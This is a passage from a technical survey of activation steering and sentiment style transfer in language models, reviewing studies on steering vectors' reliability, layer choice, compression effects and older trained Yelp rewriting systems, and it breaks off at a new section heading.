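Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduce the noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by one of two answer letters, A or B. One letter stands for the behaviour they want to increase, such as refusing a request, and the other for its opposite. The steering vector is

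v = (1/N) × Σ [a(question, desired answer) − a(question, opposite answer)],

where a is the activation at the answer letter and N is the number of questions.

This is the familiar offset vector, except that the positive and negative examples contain the same questions, so a difference in topic can't affect the average. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for the answer letters A and B always form separate groups, so the vector would still partly encode the letter if the desired answer were always A.

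Contrastive Activation Addition adds the vector at one layer, to every position after the user's prompt, so it acts directly on each new word. Activation Addition changes only the start of the prompt. The next table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer with the target behaviour across 50 new questions.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
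|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Agreeing with the user to please them | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the first two vectors increased the behaviours they targeted, and subtracting them reduced those behaviours, but adding the third vector slightly reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase. The vectors also affected free-form answers, as rated by GPT-4, although applying them more strongly made the text worse.

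*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, 2025) also found limits to averaging, with little benefit from using more than about 80 samples. That is close to the 100 exemplars per class used in many of the sentence experiments.

### Recorded activations against trained vectors

Panickssery and colleagues did not test sentiment, but Konen and colleagues did, and they compared recorded activations directly with vectors extracted by search. For each style s, they compute

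v(s) = (mean vector for texts in style s) − (mean vector for texts in all the other styles).

The vectors on the right-hand side of the formula are either recorded activations or extracted vectors. Because the formula contrasts one style with all the others, the user doesn't need to know what style the model would otherwise have written in. With only two classes, as in the Yelp data, v(s) is the usual offset vector.

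They added these vectors to layers 18 to 20 of Alpaca-7B while it answered 99 prompts. Fifty were factual, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 allowed a more personal answer, such as "What do German bread rolls taste like?". They then scored the answers with automatic sentiment and emotion classifiers.

On the subjective prompts, both kinds of Yelp vector shifted the sentiment, and recorded activations had the stronger effect. Making answers more positive worked better than making them more negative. Factual answers hardly changed, which is reasonable because a painter's name leaves little room for sentiment. To check that recorded activations didn't have a stronger effect just because there were more of them, Konen and colleagues also compared the two methods on the same sentences.

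They also tried asking for a style by adding "Write the answer in a positive manner" to the prompt. This had little effect on sentiment, but similar instructions for emotions, such as anger, worked much better. Alpaca-7B was an early instruction-following model, so the weak result for sentiment may not hold for later ones.

For emotions, they used Reddit comments labelled with joy, anger, sadness, fear, disgust or surprise. Vectors from recorded activations clearly raised the score of the target emotion. The search had produced only 89 usable vectors, about 15 per emotion, so the trained version had little to average. For writing style, they contrasted Shakespeare with modern translations, and one steered answer described happiness as a state in which "the soul duly commends itself to the Lord". They say writing style needs more investigation.

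Two of their examples show familiar problems. When the vector was added too strongly, an answer about a fictional character kept repeating the word "sadly". When they asked about a typical family's day in 1980 while adding the positive Yelp vector, the model described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. Both Yelp classes consist mostly of restaurant reviews, so a general food component should largely cancel out, but perhaps positive reviews mention food more often than negative ones, as in the example of the waiter and the soup.

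A follow-up study, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested whether people notice the change. In it, 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings to text from a version of Llama 3 8B with the vectors added at every layer. On a scale from 0 to 7, the average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, and fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. Joy peaked at 4.63 and then fell to 3.83 as the strength increased further. Surprise didn't increase. Stronger steering made the texts harder to understand, and the researchers recommend a strength of about 0.15, less than half the maximum they tested.

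The human rating for anger rose from 0.91 to 3.10, while the classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2. Judged by the classifier alone, steering towards anger would have seemed mostly unsuccessful.

### Is there a sentiment direction?

Steering works best if the model represents sentiment along one direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for such a direction in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. They made up reviews by filling the template "I thought this movie was ..., I ... it" with either positive or negative words. They then recorded the activations at the adjectives and calculated a direction in five ways, including the difference of means.

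The methods gave similar directions. In the first layer of the small GPT-2, the mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from a trained classifier and 0.83 with one from clustering. Clustering sorts the activations into two groups without information about which words are positive, so it comes close to using no labels, although the researchers had chosen words of only two kinds.

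A direction can separate positive from negative words without the model using it. To check, Tigges and colleagues changed only the part of a hidden state that lies along the direction. If d is the direction, with length 1, and h and h* are the hidden states for two texts with opposite sentiment, they replace h by

h′ = h + [(h* − h) · d] d.

Everything at right angles to d stays the same. They then checked whether Pythia-1.4B's judgement of the text switched to the opposite sentiment.

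| How they found the direction | Invented reviews switched (%) | Real review phrases switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training it to have the largest effect on the output | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Difference of means | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Trained classifier | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Clustering | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Random direction | 0.0 | 0.6 |

All of the sentiment directions had far more effect than a random one, so the model uses them. But the difference of means, the method behind most vector arithmetic, switched only about one in six judgements on real phrases. The direction trained to produce this effect did much better, though Tigges and colleagues warn that this method can overfit. Steering could have a larger effect than this test, because it can multiply the offset by any strength, while the test only swaps values between ordinary texts at a single layer.

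They also removed the direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8B. They tested the change on real review sentences that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is much stronger than the evidence for the single sentiment neuron, whose deletion hardly mattered once Donnelly and Roegiest had retrained the classifier. The two tests differ, however, because Pythia was not retrained after the direction was removed.

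The model stores much of the sentiment information at punctuation. Removing the direction only at commas, which have no sentiment of their own, lowered the accuracy to 82% and accounted for nearly half of the total loss. In invented stories with sentences such as "John hates parties", the researchers replaced the activations at either the words or the commas with those from a version expressing the opposite feeling. Both changes had almost the same effect on the model's prediction of how John would feel. Full stops also became more important as more irrelevant text followed the phrase, and after 22 irrelevant tokens they mattered slightly more than the phrase itself.

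The representation also depends on context. In "You never fail", "fail" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side in later layers. An offset added in a middle layer can therefore act on something closer to the whole phrase's meaning than an offset between word vectors can.

Most of these tests concern how the model judges sentiment, not how it writes. In one writing test, Tigges and colleagues started from an enthusiastic film review. As they subtracted larger multiples of the direction, the model's continuations became steadily more negative but stayed fairly coherent. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may be the shared part of several more specific sentiment directions.

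### A positive continuation is not a rewrite

Konen and colleagues distinguish style transfer, which changes a given text, from steering, which produces a response in a chosen style. If a review begins "The soup was cold", a steered model might continue with the positive text "but the dessert was wonderful", whereas sentiment transfer would change the sentence to "The soup was delicious". The relevance score that Turner and colleagues use doesn't test for sentiment transfer, because it only measures whether a continuation resembles the prompt in meaning. For Llama 3, the score fell from 0.43 to 0.28 with steering.

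In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) use "sentiment transfer" to mean continuing a negative sentence with positive text. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat shortened one-star Yelp reviews in a question-and-answer format and did not ask the model to rewrite them. Their best steering vectors, computed from pairs of negative and positive reviews, raised the share of positive outputs from 24% to 87%.

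That figure excludes the most repetitive outputs, and nobody scored how much of the original content the outputs kept. In one example, a complaint about a car rental company that refused to match a price became "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff, highly recommended!" The output turns the complaints about price and staff into praise but omits the car and the three-day rental.

For transfer, the prompt has to contain the source sentence and an instruction to rewrite it. As with TextSETTR, this makes the content easier to keep but also lets the model copy the sentence unchanged.

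The wording of the instruction determines what researchers can conclude from the experiment. According to Brumley and colleagues, the earlier work that introduced the type of steering vector they used added the word "Paraphrase:" after the source sentence. This is an instruction to rewrite the sentence, but it doesn't mention sentiment, so any consistent change of sentiment has to come from the vector. Brumley and colleagues left the word out to measure steering without help from a prompt. If the instruction is to write a positive sentence, the model may make most of the change without steering, so researchers can measure what steering adds only by comparing the results with those from the same prompt and no vector.

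Lai, Hangya and Fraser made that comparison on Yelp in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (2024). They asked Llama 3 8B to turn each sentence into one of the opposite sentiment. They switched off neurons that were strongly active for the source sentiment but not for the target, rather than adding a vector, and adjusted the word probabilities to keep the text fluent. Accuracy rose only from 52.8% to 54.7% for negative to positive, and from 76.4% to 77.9% for positive to negative. Similarity to the input fell by less than one point in both directions. Gains this small could be due to chance, and the prompt clearly accounted for most of the accuracy.

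The edit did help in some cases where the unedited model copied its input. Llama 3 returned a complaint about a "super dry" slice unchanged, while the edited model wrote "The slice was moist and taste good." But the prompt had also told the model to "maintain the meaning" of the sentence, which contradicts the request to change its sentiment, so the prompt may have partly caused the copying.

More recent work uses steering vectors to rewrite existing text, though not to change its sentiment. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) rewrite a text in another author's style and check both the style and the similarity to the source. They combine separate vectors for features such as tone and structure. On Reddit and Twitter posts, this matched the target style better than the single vectors of Konen and colleagues.

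They also set the strength separately for each text, raising it until the output starts repeating itself or fails to end, and then lowering it. This needs no sentiment classifier, so it could help with the problem that no single λ suits every sentence. But the strongest shift that still gives fluent text may be larger than necessary, and for sentiment transfer a smaller one might keep more of the original sentence.

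## Tests of when steering works and when it fails (2024–2026)

Early steering experiments mostly reported averages over many inputs, which can look good even when steering pushes a large share of the inputs the wrong way. From 2024, researchers measured the effect on each input separately, starting with multiple-choice questions, where this is easy to do, and later moving to free text.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

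Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 40 sets of questions, most of them about a model's behaviour and opinions. One set, for example, tests whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. For each question they computed

m = (score of the desired answer) − (score of the other answer),

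where the scores are the numbers that the model's output head gives to the two answer tokens. They did this at seven strengths λ between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope "steerability". A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the answer it was meant to favour.

The slopes varied widely within every set. In several sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes, and some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Part of the variation came from which letter marked the desired answer. In some sets the model was easier to steer when it was "B", and in others when it was "A", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when computing the vectors.

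Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer on both models they tested, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Later results suggest that the model and the settings matter too. Questions about immediate rewards were among the hard ones in 2024, but in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) raised Gemma 2 9B's preference for the immediate reward from 24% to 98% on a test of this behaviour. They chose the layer and steering strength separately for each behaviour and tried strengths up to 10.

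### Do the exemplars agree on a direction?

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025; preprint February 2026), Braun looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to compute the vectors. Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions, computing each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it at λ = 1 on 500 other questions. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 3% to 50% of the test questions, depending on the set, and on about a third overall.

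Each pair gives one difference vector Δᵢ, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. Braun's measure of directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the differences and s:

agreement = (1/N) × Σ (Δᵢ · s) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖s‖).

Two small invented sets show what it measures. All eight difference vectors have a length of 5.

| | Aligned set | Scattered set |
|---|---|---|
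| Difference vectors | (5, 0), (5, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) | (5, 0), (4, 3), (−3, 4), (0, −5) |
| Average s | (4.5, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Cosine similarity of each with s | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.95, 0.95, −0.32, −0.32 |
| Agreement | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Length of the differences ÷ length of s | 1.1 | 3.2 |

In the scattered set, much of the differences' length cancels out in the average, and s points away from two of the four. Adding s moves those two examples partly backwards, and a higher strength moves them further.

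In Braun's data, the differences were about twice as long as s in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a set had the same length, the agreement would be 1 divided by this ratio, or roughly 0.5 in the best sets and below 0.25 in the worst. So even for behaviours that steer well, the differences are far from sharing one direction. The lengths varied about as much, relative to their average, in steerable sets as in unsteerable ones, so Braun attributes the failures to conflicting directions rather than a need for different strengths.

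The other measure, called d′, describes how well s separates the two kinds of activation. Braun projects every activation onto the straight line through the two class means and computes

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋)/2),

which is the distance between the means divided by the typical spread within a class. For two bell-shaped classes with a d′ of 4, a cut halfway between the means puts only about 2% of the activations on the wrong side. With a d′ of 1, it misplaces 31%. In the most steerable sets the two classes hardly overlapped along this line, and in the least steerable ones they overlapped considerably.

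Across the 36 sets, both higher agreement and higher d′ went with larger average effects and fewer reversals. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured the strength of this relationship in six newer models on 38 sets of questions. Agreement had a correlation with steerability of between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better overall, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.82:

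SNR = ‖s‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones).

Across all the models combined, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for differences between datasets, and also after controlling for differences between layers.

To find out why the ratio predicts success, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known direction plus random other features. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the difference of means recovered the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). It was only weakly related to how many other features were active and unrelated to how much the features' directions overlapped.

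### Can one straight direction stand for a behaviour?

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour, because the method adds the same vector to every activation. The main alternative explanation is that such a direction exists but the examples don't identify it well. Having too few examples can't be the main problem, since most vectors computed from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector computed from all 500 available pairs.

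Braun also tried seven kinds of example prompt, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some with five worked examples. These gave quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors worked about equally well on average. With each kind of prompt, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of the test questions. Braun takes this as evidence that the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour and that better examples won't solve it.

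In the same experiment, adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts made the differences agree more in direction but didn't make steering more reliable. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt, but raising it doesn't fix unreliable steering. Braun acknowledges that the findings are correlations and suggests that agreement and steerability may both result from a coherent representation of the behaviour. The test questions always had the format of the simplest prompts, which may have disadvantaged the vectors from the other prompts.

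The multiple-choice format may explain some of the disagreement between difference vectors. Each vector includes the difference between two answer tokens, such as "A" and "B", and this part changes sign when the answers swap places. Averaging cancels this part out, but it makes the individual vectors vary more, especially if the behaviour has a weak effect on the activations. Sentiment transfer uses whole sentences without answer letters as examples, so the agreement could be higher for sentiment than for these behaviours. Neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the agreement for sentiment.

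A model can also encode a concept without having a usable direction for it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the difference of means fails when the activations encode a concept only nonlinearly. Braun recommends more flexible transformations for such cases but did not test any.

### Choosing the layer with d′

The measures work well for narrowing the search for a good layer to steer. This search normally means trying every layer at several strengths. Hundia and colleagues shortened it using d′, which can be computed for every layer from the activations already used to build the steering vector, without running the model again. They tested five behaviours in three models, with 22 candidate layers and five strengths, or 110 combinations per behaviour.

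On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best possible improvement in five runs. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and achieved 97%. When the models wrote free text, trying the top three layers achieved a median of 90–100%, depending on which tokens the activations came from.

Choosing a good layer does little for a behaviour that is hard to steer. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B gave the answer that flatters the user in 86% of cases. Steering towards flattery at the three layers with the highest d′ lowered this to 82%, and steering at the best layer found in the full search raised it only to 88%.

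Hundia and colleagues also tested whether they could tell if steering had succeeded on an output from its position on the line between the class means. This worked for multiple-choice behaviours with a high d′, but not consistently for free text, so someone rewriting reviews would still have to check each one.

### Strength and quality in summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025, published in the Findings of EACL 2026), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Summarizing is closer to sentiment transfer than continuing a review is, because a summary has to stay true to a source text. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and computed vectors for sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity, each from 100 contrasting pairs of texts.

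Without steering, summaries from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were neutral on average. They became steadily more positive or negative as the steering strength moved away from zero. Their similarity to the reference summaries stayed stable for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell outside that range.

Quality dropped substantially in all the models beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction. At first the summaries were still fluent but contained invented facts that suited the requested sentiment, such as happy events that the article didn't mention. At higher strengths they broke down into repeated words. Sentiment steering produced more invented facts than readability steering did. These fluent inventions are a bigger problem for sentiment transfer than the repeated words, because perplexity can't detect them. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. Braun and colleagues suspect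 that strong steering pushes the activations outside the model's normal range, which is similar to Xu and colleagues' explanation for their autoencoder.

They also compared steering with asking the model for a sentiment. The table shows the average sentiment of news summaries written by the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters.

| Method | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| Steering, λ = −2 | −0.55 |
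| Steering, λ = −1 | −0.30 |
| Prompt discouraging positive sentiment | −0.30 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 |
| Prompt encouraging positive sentiment | 0.27 |
| Steering, λ = 1 | 0.20 |
| Steering, λ = 2 | 0.79 |

At a strength of 1, steering does no better than the prompts. It clearly beats them only at a strength of 2, where quality is already at risk, particularly in a model this small. In larger models, steering and prompting had about equal effects, and prompting hardly affected quality.

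Combining prompting with steering worked better than either alone. In Gemma 3 12B, a suitable prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 shifted the average sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. The combination also damages text at high strengths, sometimes more than steering alone, so the benefit comes from needing only a low strength.

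Another remedy was to steer only when necessary. Braun and colleagues projected each token's activation onto the line between the two class means and skipped the shift if the activation was already beyond the average positive example. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to quality on all three datasets. It weakened control over sentiment little or not at all, but weakened control over readability considerably more.

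All of these scores are automatic, and Braun and colleagues caution that such metrics can miss subtle invented facts.

### Sentiment steering in compressed models

People often run language models in a compressed form, with each weight stored in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Rounding the weights changes the activations slightly, which could distort a steering vector. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) tested this on versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, computing a new sentiment vector for each version.

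The same steering strength can have different effects in different versions, so they compared the versions at equal effect. They increased the strength until the sentiment had changed by a set fraction, usually half, of the largest change they could produce. They then measured how many more school mathematics problems the model got wrong with steering than without it.

In the uncompressed models, this lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. The 8-bit versions lost 1 point less on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 points more, so 8-bit compression made no meaningful difference. For the 4-bit versions, the interval ran from 6.7 points less to 3.3 points more, which is too wide to show whether compression made a meaningful difference. The vectors changed little, with a cosine similarity to those from the uncompressed models of at least 0.989 at 8 bits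 and 0.945 at 4 bits.

These losses apply to moderate steering. The procedure switched to a weaker effect whenever the uncompressed model lost 10 points or more, so the results for that model couldn't include losses that large. Compression alone can do more harm than steering. Before any steering, the 4-bit version of Mistral solved 36.5% of the problems, while the uncompressed version solved 54.5%.

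Bhandari and Wade first planned to measure the loss of ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but scores stayed flat at every steering strength. The model writes only one token per question, and they added the vector only at the latest position, so they applied it only once per question. When they added it at every position, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss damage that builds up over a longer text.

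They found abrupt failures when they steered the length of the models' reasoning instead of sentiment. Steering toward longer reasoning worked gradually at first, but then the models kept writing until they reached the token limit. Steering toward shorter reasoning cut its length by only 12–30% before the models suddenly wrote nothing. Compression hardly changed this pattern.

The highest strength at which lengthening was still safe ranged from 4 for Mistral to 200 for Gemma 2 9B, a fiftyfold difference. Much of this is because the models' activations differ in size. As a share of the typical length of the hidden state at the steered layer, the limits are about 15% for Qwen, 38% for Mistral, 50% for Gemma and 85% for Llama. That is still almost a sixfold range, so a strength that is safe in one model may not be safe in another, even after rescaling.

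### Contexts unlike the exemplars

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied a vector computed without them. Behaviours that were easy to steer without the instructions usually remained so, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the average effect was smaller. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback, because people usually steer a model to do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

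Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, studied transfer between writing tasks using PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes summaries and emails to suit a user's stylistic preferences. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they computed vectors for 36 preferences from answers to general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength that expressed the preference best while keeping the text coherent, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

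Even on the original kind of question, steering toward some traits hardly produced them or made the text incoherent. Formal and informal tone, bullet points, rhetorical questions and words in capitals were among the ten most successful traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplays, conditional sentences and a question-and-answer structure were among the ten least successful. Subbiah and colleagues explain that the successful traits affect the whole text, while rhyme, for example, matters mostly at the ends of lines. This fits a method that adds the same vector at every token. By that reasoning, sentiment should be fairly easy to steer when a whole text is meant to be positive or negative, and harder when only one word of a sentence should change.

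Some traits become weaker instead of stronger when their vector is added. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) allows for this when it sorts traits by how they respond to increasing steering strength.

When Subbiah and colleagues used the same vectors and settings for summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person writing and headers transferred badly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that adding a style to summaries is less natural for the model because summaries are impersonal. Some of the apparent change may come from the scoring, because a different model, GPT-4o, judged the summaries and emails on a different scale.

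### Interference between attributes

Steering one attribute can change another. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Braun and colleagues found that adding the toxicity vector also made summaries more negative, but adding the sentiment vector didn't make them noticeably more toxic. They point out that negative text needn't be toxic. Safety training may also contribute to the asymmetry, since these models' output became toxic only when the steering was strong enough to ruin the text. The angle between the two vectors can't explain the asymmetry by itself, because it is the same in both directions.

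Subbiah and colleagues tried to make models express two traits at once. A single vector scored about 76 out of 100 for trait expression in Qwen and 72 in Llama. The table shows the average score across both traits when they combined two vectors, followed by the text's coherence, also out of 100.

| How they combined the vectors | Qwen: expression, coherence | Llama: expression, coherence |
|---|---|---|
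| Removed the overlap between them and added them | 47, 37 | 57, 56 |
| Added them at different layers | 50, 41 | 53, 48 |
| Averaged them at their individual strengths | 45, 48 | 52, 65 |
| Averaged them at equal length, layer 16 | 37, 97 | 46, 95 |
| Averaged them at equal length, layer 20 | 56, 76 | 49, 88 |

Every method weakened the traits considerably. Removing the overlap between vectors, which was possible only when both belonged at the same layer, did not prevent this, so overlap is unlikely to be the whole problem. Even at right angles, two vectors of equal length add up to a shift about 1.4 times as long as either one, and four add up to a shift twice as long, so text that was coherent with one vector may become incoherent with several.

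Averaging vectors of equal length avoids the larger shift but weakens each trait. With n vectors at right angles and a fixed overall strength α, each trait receives α/n, and the total shift has length α/√n. With four traits, each would get a quarter of the strength, and the total shift would be half as long as for one trait. This fits Subbiah and colleagues' results on the summaries and emails, where adding traits made the text from this method more coherent but the traits weaker. With four traits, the text from most of the methods expressed none of them on average. They suggest increasing α as the number of traits grows, but giving each of the four its full strength would again make the shift twice as long as for one trait.

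## Comparison with trained and prompted rewriting systems (2018–2026)

The autoencoders and the frozen GPT-2 both performed about as well as the cross-aligned autoencoder of 2017. From 2018 on, other systems trained on the same kind of labelled sentences did much better. More recently, people have also been able to ask a language model to rewrite the sentence.

### Deleting the sentiment and writing it again

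*Delete and Retrieve*, the best system in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, relies on the observation that a few words usually carry a sentence's sentiment. To find them in a negative sentence, it computes for every phrase u of up to four words

s(u) = (count of u in negative sentences + 1) / (count of u in positive sentences + 1),

and deletes the phrase if s(u) is above 15. Suppose "bland" occurs 300 times in negative sentences and nine times in positive ones. Its score is 301/10, or about 30, so the system deletes it. "Soup" occurs about equally often in both, scores around 1 and stays.

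The system then searches the positive sentences for one whose remaining words resemble "the soup was" and takes its sentiment phrase, which is more likely to be "delicious" than "friendly". Finally, a recurrent network combines the kept words and the new phrase into a sentence. Vector arithmetic has no search step. It applies the same shift to sentences about soups and sentences about waiters, and the decoder has to find a suitable word for each.

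Human raters scored rewrites of 400 Yelp sentences from 1 to 5 for grammar, content and sentiment. A rewrite counted as successful if it got at least 4 on all three. Delete and Retrieve succeeded on 29% of the sentences, the cross-aligned autoencoder on 14% and human writers on 75%. Returning the positive sentence found by the search, without rewriting it, succeeded on 25%. Many Yelp sentences are evidently so generic that someone has already written an acceptable version with the opposite sentiment.

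Sudhakar, Upadhyay and Maheswaran (2019), in *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer*, built B-GST by replacing the counting and the recurrent network with pretrained models. They trained BERT to classify sentiment and deleted the words that one of its attention heads weighted most. In a check on 200 sentences, this removed all the sentiment words from 89% of them and wrongly removed other words from 12%. The figures for the counting method were 67% and 29%. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, then wrote a sentence from the remaining words and a marker for the target sentiment. A version that also retrieved a phrase scored worse.

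On Yelp, annotators preferred B-GST's rewrite overall in 69% of comparisons and Delete and Retrieve's in 13%. B-GST makes mistakes when a complaint isn't a single adjective. For example, it rewrote a complaint that a store looks dumpy and its management needs to change as "the store is looking great and management to perfection".

### Back-translation with sentiment labels

*Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) describes the system that outperformed TextSETTR. (Sandeep Subramanian is not the Nishant Subramani who extracted vectors from GPT-2.) The paper questions the common assumption that a rewriter needs a representation without sentiment. Other researchers had tried to remove the sentiment by training the encoder against a discriminator. In one such model, the discriminator's accuracy fell to 52%, close to chance, but a new classifier trained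 afterwards on the same vectors recovered the sentiment 85% of the time.

Subramanian and colleagues therefore leave the sentiment in the representation and train the decoder to override it. Training combines two tasks:

1. The model receives a damaged sentence and its true label, and restores the sentence.
2. The model rewrites a sentence with a different label, then receives its own rewrite and the true label, and has to recover the original.

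The second task is the back-translation that TextSETTR later adopted, with a style vector in place of the label.

If the decoder could attend to the encoder's output for every word, it could easily copy the input. To limit copying, the system merges the outputs for each group of five words into one vector by taking the largest value in each coordinate. Larger groups make the model copy less of the input.

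In a human comparison on Yelp, judges preferred this system in 54% of cases and Delete and Retrieve in 21%, with no preference in the rest. It also worked on whole reviews of up to 100 words, with a sentiment accuracy of 87.4% and a self-BLEU of 54.5. The two-level VAE had reached a similar accuracy with vector arithmetic but lost much of the specific content.

### A hidden sentence instead of a hidden vector

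He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, start from a different idea. They treat every negative sentence x as if someone had produced it from a positive counterpart y that nobody recorded. Training maximises

(expected log-probability of x given y) − KL(q(y|x) ‖ p(y)),

where q(y|x) is the model's distribution over possible counterparts and p(y) is a language model trained on positive sentences. The VAE has the same objective, but its hidden variable is a vector, while here it is a sentence. The first term rewards a counterpart from which the model can reconstruct x, so it has to keep the content. The second rewards a counterpart that reads like a real positive sentence.

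The penalty also contains an entropy term, which discourages the model from repeating the same few outputs. When He and colleagues removed this term, the model often wrote "I love this place". Accuracy was 88.4%, but self-BLEU fell from 48.4 to 31.5. The perplexity of the positive outputs was 8.8, compared with 32.0 for real positive sentences.

### The Yelp scores

These papers use different classifiers and different versions of BLEU, so their scores shouldn't be ranked together. The next table shows how much the scores of two older systems depend on who measured them.

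| Scores from | Cross-aligned autoencoder: accuracy (%), BLEU | Delete and Retrieve: accuracy (%), BLEU | BLEU compares output with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* | 73.7, 3.1 | 88.7, 8.4 | human rewrite |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 72, 6.8 | 79, 16.0 | human rewrite |
| Sudhakar and colleagues | 72.7, 48.0 | 89.3, 58.0 | input |
| Xu and colleagues | 74.0, 20.7 | 88.1, 36.7 | input |

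Subramanian et al. and Sudhakar et al. both scored the released outputs of Delete and Retrieve. The same sentences had an accuracy of 79% with one classifier and 89.3% with another. Even the BLEU scores against the input differ by more than 20 points, so the BLEU implementations must differ. But all four papers agree that Delete and Retrieve is the better of the two systems.

Comparisons within a single paper are safer. In the following table, only rows from the same paper are comparable.

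| Paper | System | Accuracy (%) | BLEU with human rewrite | BLEU with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudhakar and colleagues | Delete and Retrieve | 89.3 | – | 58.0 |
| | B-GST | 87.3 | – | 71.0 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Copying the input | 13 | 30.6 | – |
| | Their system, three settings | 87 / 85 / 74 | 14.6 / 24.2 / 31.2 | – |
| He and colleagues | Cross-aligned autoencoder | 79.5 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
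| | Lample's approach, re-implemented | 87.2 | 17.0 | 44.9 |
| | Their system | 87.9 | 18.7 | 48.4 |

At its most conservative setting, the system by Subramanian and colleagues produced output slightly closer to the human rewrites than a copy of the input was, and it still changed the sentiment in 74% of cases. None of the systems that Pang and Gimpel compared had come closer to the human rewrites than a copy did.

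He and colleagues report a gain of 1.7 BLEU points over Lample's approach, measured against human rewrites, but this is much smaller than the variation Tikhonov and colleagues found between training runs. The gap between these two systems and vector arithmetic is far larger. Linear interpolation between the DAAE's published scores gives a self-BLEU of about 10 at 87.9% accuracy, compared with 48.4 for He's system. The test sets and classifiers differ, but the cross-aligned autoencoder has a self-BLEU of 12.4 in both papers, so a difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the 38-point gap.

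Unlike the autoencoders, the system from He et al. also beats the copy-or-replace program. At the same accuracy of 87.9%, the program's self-BLEU would be about 12, a quarter of the system's.

### Asking a language model for the rewrite

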